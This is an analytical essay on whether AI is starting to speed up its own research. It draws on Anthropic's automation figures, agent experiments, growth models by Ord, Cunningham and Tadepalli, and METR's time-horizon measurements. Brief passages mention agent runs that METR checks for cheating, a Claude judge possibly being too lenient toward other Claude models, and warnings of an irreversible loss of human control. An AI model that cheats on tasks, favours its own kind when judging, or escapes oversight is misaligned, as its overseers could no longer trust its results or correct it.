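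Its best-known figure is that Claude, Anthropic's family of models, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that engineers merged, or accepted into the company's main codebase, in May 2026. Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude's share was in the low single digits. The company's leaders have estimated 90 per cent or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic regards the lower figure as conservative because it can't trace all of Claude's contributions and because some of the remaining lines came from other software rather than people.

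The share measures who typed the code, not who decided what it should do. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views of AI-assisted research. Some observers see it as the early stages of Good's feedback loop. Others see something more like the move from paper to spreadsheets, or from machine code to modern programming languages. The comparison with programming languages is apt because compilers, which translate an engineer's code into instructions for a chip, already write nearly all machine code, and nobody calls this a singularity. A high share of code fits both views, so to choose between them we need to know how far Claude has also taken over the decisions.

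We also need to know whether research is getting faster. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In March it asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because the research organisation METR has found that developers can overestimate AI's help.

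In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its AI research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe the work was going twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This is compatible with large gains for individuals. If AI makes half the work behind a research result four times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, research goes only 1.6 times as fast overall. Anthropic has seen this effect in its own coding, where Claude now produces code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck.

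### Experiments and choices

Anthropic gives each new model the same research task. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to cut the running time as far as it can, without failing any of the tests that the original version passed. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

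If the original code took an hour, Opus 4's version would take 20 minutes and Mythos Preview's about 70 seconds. Opus 4 had already removed two thirds of the running time, but Mythos Preview's version would allow about 17 times as many experiments on the same computers as Opus 4's. Anthropic says the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and that it shouldn't be read as a speed-up in real training. Comparing models on the same task is more informative, and that comparison shows a large improvement.

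Choosing experiments is closer to what Good had in mind. In a project published in April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of agents the task of finding out whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Their score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If these were 60 and 80 per cent, for example, reaching 70 per cent would close half the gap.

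Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent over 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells. So the agents showed they could search for a method without supervision when they had a clear score to improve, which is also what reinforcement learning trains them to do.

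Research usually has no such score, and much of the skill is knowing what to try next. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a staff member had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the person or the model had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64 per cent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

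These percentages don't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because the company had picked moments when people chose badly. In the same comparison on 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. The improvement from one model to the next is better evidence, since every model faced the same cases. Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue.

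### What it means for Claude to lead

In September 2026, Anthropic introduced a broader measure, a prototype called the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI. At level 0, AI has no part in the work. At level 3, "collaborates", AI can do large portions of a task while a person directs it closely. At level 4, "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it would identify a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with nobody involved.

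By this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none was at level 5. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time.

Some accounts of the index make "leads" sound stronger than it is. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes that Claude "drives" the work, and Chan and colleagues describe the work as "autonomously completed" with high-level supervision. On the scale, AI can lead a task without finishing all of it, and a person still sets the task. The leader of a research group normally decides what the group studies, which is closer to level 5.

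The number also warrants caution because Anthropic's own models made the ratings, using internal documents and Slack messages. A Claude model might be too generous to other Claude models or take a confident progress report at face value, but it could also be too harsh. Nobody outside the company has repeated the ratings with human judges. A constant bias would affect the trend less than the level, but a false trend could appear if Anthropic changed the rating model or if staff began to document their use of agents more fully.

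Even an accurate figure for the share of work Claude leads would not measure how much faster the work gets done. Suppose a team completes 74 tasks in a month without AI. Six months later, it completes the same 74 in a month, and Claude leads another 26 that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude now leads 26 per cent of the work, but the team finishes the original tasks no sooner. Anthropic reports that its staff use Claude for this kind of additional work, such as building exploratory tools and fixing long-neglected problems. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that the supervising engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. These made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, but may have done little to speed up the development of the next model.

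OpenAI similarly announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. GovAI's summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues cites OpenAI's report that its systems now do such tasks routinely. But Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. "Intern" is therefore a fair word for a system that needs supervision, although this one also works very fast and in thousands of copies.

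### A turning point that may be near

Chan and colleagues combine these company reports with benchmark results and ask what would happen if AI took over the rest of the research. They focus on software, which includes the methods, data and code used to make AI. A laboratory can use a better model to help develop the next one almost immediately, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction. AI research may also be easier to automate than most other work, because it is done mainly on computers, it has many clear measures of success, and the companies know their own working methods better than anyone else's.

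Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. The companies now employ thousands. If a new method halves the computing power that a model needs for the same work, the same machines can run twice as many copies, and seven such halvings would give 128 times as many. They think that even the present pace of efficiency improvements could enlarge this workforce a hundredfold in months or years, while the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

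A hundred times as many researchers would not make a hundred times as many discoveries. Good ideas may get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, training runs can take three months or more, and a few tasks that are hard to automate could delay all the others. Chan and colleagues think the loop could overcome these obstacles but call the evidence preliminary and mixed.

They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and think full automation in that time is a serious possibility. They add that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028. The *AI 2027* group, which made this feedback loop widely known, also places the decisive step in the future, with median dates for strong AGI ranging from 2030 to 2035.

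Anthropic's forecast is closer to Chan and colleagues' view than to Altman's podcast remark. It describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the development while people set the direction and judge the results, or AI builds its successors alone. Anthropic thinks we are probably heading for the second. It imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or more, which would be an enormous change but not the runaway that Good described.

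Preparing for an intelligence explosion is also easier to justify than using the word "singularity". Chan and colleagues want governments to require reports on how much AI research is automated, develop ways of slowing it down if necessary, and draw up emergency plans. They argue that the stakes justify these steps despite the uncertainty, and that governments would have no time to take them once an explosion had begun. Someone who put the chance of an explosion at 10 per cent could accept all of that, but would have to reject the claim that we are already in the singularity, if the word means an explosion in progress.

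### Who gains from the claim

A common objection is that the people who make these claims profit from them. A company that seems close to the most important invention in history can more easily raise money and attract staff. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) complains that many of Altman's statements resemble "hustles" or "pitches" more than attempts to think seriously about the future. Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* takes the possibility of an explosion seriously but advises readers to treat company predictions with some skepticism.

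Altman may have a commercial interest in the word "gentle" as well, since a company that wants investment without heavy regulation would have good reason to promise a change that is both immense and harmless. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz accuses him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it won't be. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, a more sympathetic article in the newsletter fasterplease, also describes the essay as partly meant to persuade, with a title that presents superintelligence as big but manageable.

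But people's financial interests don't reliably predict what they say. Huang sells the chips the boom depends on, yet he dismisses the singularity as made up. LeCun's company stands to gain if language models turn out to be a dead end. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both called for slower development. That seems to go against their commercial interests, though a cynic could reply that restrictions often benefit companies that are already ahead.

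Chief executives are not the only people concerned about the pace. Hinton and Bengio work outside the companies, and the Future of Life Institute reports that both think superintelligence could arrive in as little as five years. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

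Some of these people have ties to the industry. Christiano was about to join the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit arm, and Anton Korinek, the economist whose work on growth appeared earlier, lists both a university and Anthropic as affiliations on the September paper. Still, it would be hard to explain all of their views by money. Their concern is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but much weaker evidence that the singularity has begun, because someone can be very worried about how fast AI is approaching a threshold it hasn't yet reached.

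We can't judge whether the claim is true from the companies' motives or the critics' sincerity. The conflict of interest matters more for the measurements, because outsiders can't easily check them. CSET notes that the public learns about the automation of AI research almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. Anthropic chose which figures to publish, designed the index and supplied both the records and the judge. It has also promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees'. They could rate a sample of the same work without Claude's help and check whether their figure is also near 26 per cent.

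## Whether AI research can accelerate itself

An outside check of Anthropic's index could show how much of the company's research Claude leads, but not whether AI progress is about to start accelerating itself. That depends on how much faster research goes as models improve, and whether the extra speed outweighs the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. In 1965, Good assumed it would. Others have since expressed his assumption as equations, and in 2026 several researchers tried to estimate the quantities in them.

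### Growth with and without an asymptote

Many of these models start from the same equation:

dA/dt = kAʳ

In the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, A is the capability of the best AI system on some scale, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent r determines how much a more capable system speeds up the next improvements. If r is 0, capability doesn't affect the rate, so A rises in a straight line. If r is ½, a system four times as capable improves twice as fast, and growth is slower than exponential. If r is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last.

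If r = 2, A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, the equation becomes dA/dt = A². Dividing both sides by A² and integrating gives 1/A = 1 − t, or A = 1/(1 − t). Capability reaches 2 after six months, 4 after nine months and 10 after just under eleven. It reaches 100 with less than four days of the year left, and it passes every finite number before the year ends. The curve climbs ever more steeply towards a vertical asymptote at t = 1, which is a mathematical singularity. If r were 1 instead, A would be only about 2.7 at the end of the year.

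In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord of Oxford University doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinity. Intelligence, computing power or something else would hit a limit first, and the equation would stop fitting. Before that, the equation could still describe a long stretch of the growth better than an exponential does.

Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity. Every r above 1, even 1.001, produces an asymptote because the equation uses a power of A. If the rate of improvement is A × log A instead, growth still outruns every exponential, because the percentage growth rate keeps rising, but A never reaches infinity in a finite time. Starting from 2, with time in years, A would be about 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It takes about eight months to square itself, whether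 from 2 to 4, from 4 to 16 or from 16 to 256, and that interval never gets shorter.

### The time each round takes

Ord thinks growth of the same general kind as A × log A is much more likely than the equations suggest, because AI doesn't improve continuously. Developers finish a model, use it to help build the next one, and start again. He calls the time each round takes the generation time. A finite number of rounds, each adding a finite amount, can't produce an infinite result. A singularity therefore needs infinitely many rounds within a limited period, which can happen only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

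Suppose the first round of improvement takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, so that infinitely many rounds fit into 12 months. If every round doubles capability, or even just adds one unit, capability passes any finite level before the year is over.

Now suppose no round can take less than a month, perhaps because a training run needs that long. The first three rounds still take ten and a half months, but the fourth takes a month instead of about three weeks, and every later round also takes a month. At the end of the year the developer has completed four rounds and has a system 16 times as capable as the original. The minimum round length removes the asymptote, however large the gain per round. Growth is still fast, since doubling every month multiplies capability by 4,096 over the next twelve rounds.

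Some minimum time for each round of improvement looks hard to avoid. Ord points out that designing a successor to today's chipmaking machines could take decades, and designing better pretraining takes months. An agent can redesign its own harness in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the model inside stayed the same. He finds it plausible that progress in an intelligence explosion would start out exponential at the pace of human research, speed up as AI took over the work, settle into a much faster exponential at machine speed, and finally level off.

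His result counts against a singularity in the mathematical sense, but it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about very fast progress. If AI made research ten times as fast and the curve otherwise kept its shape, we would get a decade of progress every year without any singularity.

Ord also warns that measurements can't settle whether a curve has an asymptote, because that depends on its entire future course and researchers can only ever measure a stretch of it. Capability that grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after would alarm everybody, but there would be no singularity if the pattern continued. Some measures could also reach infinity without much happening. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes at a stated success rate. A model that became perfectly reliable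 at the kinds of task in the test would have an infinite time horizon, even if it couldn't learn a new job.

### How strong the loop has to be

For most purposes, whether growth can keep speeding up on its own matters more than whether it has an asymptote. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define an acceleration as self-sustaining if AI can drive it without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because, as two of them explain in a note for METR, people use it for feedback of very different strengths.

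Their model tracks algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power developers need to train an AI model of a given capability. If a new method halves the computing power needed, efficiency doubles. Past gains in efficiency affect the rate of new ones in two ways. They usually make the next discovery harder, since researchers find the easy ones early. They also make AI models more capable, and more capable models help with the research.

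Economists measure such effects as elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one per cent change in another. Acceleration sustains itself if

self-feedback + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

The two effects in brackets multiply because one acts through the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency directly raises the rate of discovery by 0.4 per cent. It also raises capability by 2 per cent, and each per cent of capability raises the rate of discovery by 0.2 per cent, which adds another 0.4 per cent. The rate of discovery rises by 0.8 per cent in total, less than the gain in efficiency, so growth slows in percentage terms. If each per cent of capability raised the rate of discovery by 0.35 per cent, the total would be 1.1 per cent and growth would speed up. This total corresponds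 to r in the earlier equation.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found that self-feedback, the effect of past progress on the pace of further progress, is well below 1 on its own, so steady progress takes more and more research effort. For AI research to accelerate itself, the added feedback from more capable AI helping with the research has to make up the difference.

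Crossing the threshold might also be easy to miss. At r = 1.1, the growth rate rises by only about 7 per cent each time capability doubles, and no current measure of AI is precise enough to detect that reliably.

### Fifteen per cent against nine

To compare this condition with the real world, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors whose product must be greater than 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort;
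- the gain in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks;
- the effect of efficiency on the ECI.

The calculation of the return to research uses an estimate that efficiency triples every year. Staff numbers and stocks of chips at the leading companies have also roughly tripled each year. Both growth rates are therefore ln 3, or about 1.1, and the return, which is their ratio, is 1. The effect of efficiency on the ECI comes from comparing models' scores with the computing power used to train them, assuming that a gain in efficiency is worth as much as the same proportional gain in computing power. The result is about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of either one, so doubling either adds about 4.5 points.

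The only missing value is the gain in research effort per ECI point. For 1 × gain × 6.5 to exceed 1, the gain must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must make research more than about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by that much.

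Companies currently triple efficiency over a year, which adds about seven ECI points, but they also triple their research effort to do it. If staff and chips stopped growing, keeping up that pace would require the seven points alone to triple research effort, with each point raising it by roughly 15 per cent.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain starting from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with its coding agent. Studies at the time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by the time of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported getting about four times as much done with AI. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point corresponded to a productivity gain of about 9 per cent. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research nearly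 twelve times as productive.

Cunningham and colleagues think even 9 per cent is very likely too high, because it rests on what staff said about themselves. The comparison is also loose, since the staff were judging Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. A larger problem is that people are only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries are about a third of the cost of developing a model. If spending shares reflect how much each input matters, as they assume elsewhere in the paper, making staff four times as productive multiplies total research effort by only about 1.6. That is nearer 3 per cent per point, and it would fit Anthropic's statement in August that its research wasn't yet going twice as fast.

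The loop may be closer to the threshold than this, because the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year in which the tools improved greatly. As a hypothetical example, if the first eight points had each added 4 per cent, the last eight would have had to add about 14 per cent each to reach a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

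The threshold itself is uncertain too. The paper lists estimates of efficiency growth from below threefold to tenfold a year, though some cover only pretraining and others the whole process of making a model. If research effort still triples each year, the same arithmetic gives these results:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
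| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With tenfold growth, the threshold falls below 9 per cent and the conclusion reverses. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become much more valuable to research. The increase also means that companies may be putting in far more effort for each gain than the calculation assumes.

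Two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" in their METR note and describe it as a first draft. It helps show which numbers matter most, but its evidence that the loop is still too weak depends heavily on one estimate of how fast efficiency grows.

### Judgement and the limits of more agents

Even if AI research can accelerate itself this year, it may not keep doing so. Suppose training involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total from 100 units to 55. Making it a million times as efficient still leaves a little over 50, so overall efficiency can never quite double, and progress would stall after an initial spurt. Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely because AI should help most where checking results takes little computing power, such as in making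 an existing model run faster. New network designs are harder to check, since testing one properly takes a large training run.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects human judgement to be the bottleneck. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that models now help to improve their successors, and he expects this to bring at least a year of rapid progress. But he thinks friction will offset much of the gain, so that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in retrospect.

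Lambert's main reason is that an agent can improve a single number, such as a model's error in predicting text, whereas a good product needs many abilities at once. He writes that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially when a team has to avoid damaging the model's other skills. The best researchers use intuition to get many ideas to work together. During Lambert's doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, there was great excitement about AutoML, software that searches for better network designs and settings, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do more than AutoML did, but not to replace top researchers soon.

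Lambert also doubts that companies can make up for weak judgement by running more agents. Copies of one model tend to come up with the same ideas. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 of them every day, and fewer still for 300. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a tenth of a job can't be split up, ten agents make the whole job about 5.3 times as fast, a thousand make it 9.9 times as fast, and no number of agents can make it more than ten times as fast.

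METR found a similar pattern when it had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that human work on the project cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents' first gains were cheap, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, so another might have gone further. Still, if returns generally fall this fast, giving agents more computing power will do little to strengthen the loop.

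Lambert argues convincingly that huge numbers of today's models would not be enough for a runaway, but his argument is weaker when applied to better models. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions showed clear improvement in judgement from one model to the next within six months. For progress to become linear, friction would have to grow about as fast as the models improve, and Lambert supports the claim that it will with experience rather than measurements. Even without a runaway, he thinks AI could soon do the work of most remote employees, which many people would call AGI.

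### Experiments, computing power and data

Even researchers with perfect judgement have to test their ideas, which takes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI devoted only about 10 per cent of its research computing power in 2024 to the final training runs of its models. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly lead to a product. If a company suddenly had a million AI researchers but no additional chips, they would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

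How much this matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. A very good researcher might need fewer experiments or learn more from small ones. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, had tried to measure this from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, with inconclusive results. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

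Larger training runs may be necessary as well. A study by Gundlach and colleagues found that many gains in algorithmic efficiency have been much bigger for large models than for small ones. The paper on self-improvement works through an extreme version of this, in which capability equals computing power multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and computing power. With 10 units of computing power, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing without more computing power.

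A good reply is that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they always expected more computing power the following year. If chips became scarce, people or AI systems would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

The supply of chips isn't fixed, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. AI companies' revenue has grown roughly threefold a year. This second loop works more slowly, but it could push progress past the threshold even if AI research on its own fell short. It also has limits. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and spending on AI research can't outgrow the economy indefinitely.

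The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people count as algorithmic progress is progress in data. If he is right, further progress depends heavily on where new data comes from. Filtering bad text from the training material seems to give a one-time benefit, but developers can keep producing tasks and scores for reinforcement learning, and AI could take over much of that work. Other researchers estimate that most new methods make better use of existing data, in which case a shortage of new data would matter less.

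These limits could slow progress in some areas and not others. AI might get rapidly better at improving algorithms, proving theorems and writing software, where computers can check the results, while its other abilities improved at the same pace as before. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a general one. It might eventually spread to other abilities, for instance if the faster research led to models that learn efficiently while in use.

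### A model with two conditions

Most equations of this kind treat many weak researchers as a substitute for one excellent researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. It would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

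Tadepalli's own model divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it gets done per unit of computing power on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less computing power for its share, but the research still can't go faster than people finish the rest. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks and has no more AI labour than before. Research therefore accelerates only if both improve fast enough. This differs from the model of Cunningham and colleagues, in which a high value for one link in the loop can compensate for a low value elsewhere.

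Each condition requires a return above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides a growth rate of 0.92 a year by a growth rate of 0.86 for research staff and gets 1.07, just above the threshold. Both growth rates are logarithmic, equivalent to multiplying by about 2.5 and 2.4 each year.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so he estimates the growth of capability from METR's time horizons. He assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none longer. He calculates from the lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's test that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. Three doublings would leave people with about 6 per cent of the original work. He attributes a little under half of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more computing power. After allowing for how much unfinished tasks delay the others,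 he gets a return of 3.45.

Both numbers are very uncertain. The efficiency return could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 2.52, and the capability return from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the ranges in the literature. The efficiency condition held in 56 per cent of them, the capability condition in 85 per cent, and both together in 49 per cent. He warns that 49 per cent isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the historical data are too noisy to estimate one. He is more confident that efficiency is the likely bottleneck, because its return was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the combinations.

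Capability passes easily in Tadepalli's calculation, whereas Cunningham and colleagues found that better models weren't yet raising research productivity enough. The two calculations measure different things. Tadepalli's capability return describes how quickly the amount of research a company could do with unlimited AI labour grows. It also relies on test tasks that have clear goals. If real research is harder to automate than METR's test tasks of the same length, as Lambert's argument implies, 3.45 is too high.

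The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes an acceleration look easier than it may be. It also assumes that AI never takes over the last few tasks, and it treats AI with better research judgement than any person as only a gain in efficiency. The last two choices could make an acceleration look harder.

In Tadepalli's equations, any self-sustaining acceleration also reaches infinity in finite time, because growth is continuous and follows a power law. If each round takes some minimum time, as in Ord's model, progress could accelerate for a while without ever becoming infinite.

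### Signs of acceleration so far

A lasting speed-up in AI research wouldn't prove that the feedback loop is strong enough to cause a runaway. If AI made research twice as fast and the benefit then stopped growing, progress would follow the same path at double the speed. But a strong loop should soon make research much faster, so the absence of a large speed-up is some evidence that a runaway hasn't started.

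Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. In its own assessment of Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic concluded that the model didn't cross this threshold and was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. People outside Anthropic report smaller gains from AI than its staff do. In an early-2026 METR survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

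Results on research tasks are mixed, which fits Lambert's account. AI models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Whole research projects seem to be harder still. In two case studies that Kirgis and colleagues published in July 2026, the researchers who did the original work rejected both of the results that AI agents had produced. Two cases are little evidence of how often agents fail, but they show that an agent can finish a project without producing research that experts accept.

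Forecasters have mostly thought a large acceleration possible but unlikely. METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, about the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency. In August 2025 the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that this rate would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. Jack Clark of Anthropic said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast doesn't necessarily contradict theirs, because an AI could build its successor without any help and still take as long as people do now, especially if it had to wait for the same experiments.

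The most useful missing evidence is a direct measurement of what a better model adds to research. Existing surveys compare working with AI to working without it, but the loop depends on how much more each new model adds than the last. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial in which a laboratory would give some research teams an older model and others a newer one, with equal computing power, and compare their progress.

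## Whether test results carry over into work and the economy

A trial of that kind would measure what a better model adds to AI research, but most definitions of transformative AI depend on its effects outside that field. People often forecast those effects from METR's chart of time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople share the chart on X to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of the world's knowledge workers. The chart shows only how well agents do on a particular set of software tasks.

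### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR first times people on each task. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating.

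METR next fits an S-shaped curve to each agent's results. In its simplest form, the curve gives the chance p that the agent completes a task of length t as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here h is the 50 per cent time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The number b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR's 80 per cent horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives a chance of 0.8. Neither horizon measures how long an agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than a person would.

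A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, the model's 50 per cent horizon was at least 16 hours, but its 80 per cent horizon was only about three. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80 per cent horizon at four hours. If 16 and three hours were exact, b would be about 0.83, and the horizon would be 68 minutes at 90 per cent, 27 minutes at 95 per cent and less than four minutes at 99 per cent. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort it. The calculation still gives a rough idea of how far a model can be from doing a day's work that nobody needs to check.

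A model with a 50 per cent success rate may still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A model that is usually right may still be too inconsistent to work unchecked. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If all the questions were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model with that result would be right on about 91 per cent of single attempts. An analyst who got one answer in eleven wrong, without knowing which one,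 would need someone to check every answer.

### Tasks longer than 16 hours

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using in May. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) explains that the original tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours. If an agent completes nearly all of them, there are few failures to use in estimating its time horizon, the task length at which its success rate would drop to one half. The fitted curve has to extend past most of the data, so small changes in a handful of results can move the horizon by many hours.

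Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), written after she had joined METR, gives two further reasons for caution. The set contains far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and METR more often had to guess how long the long ones would take a person. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, but she still concluded that her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year had been much too conservative.

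The same proportional increase in human time may also add different amounts of difficulty for an AI model. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people about two minutes and those that take 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon could rise sharply across the easy range even if its ability were growing at a constant rate. Outside that range the relationship is close to what METR assumed, so Fithian's result doesn't undermine the long-run trend as a whole.

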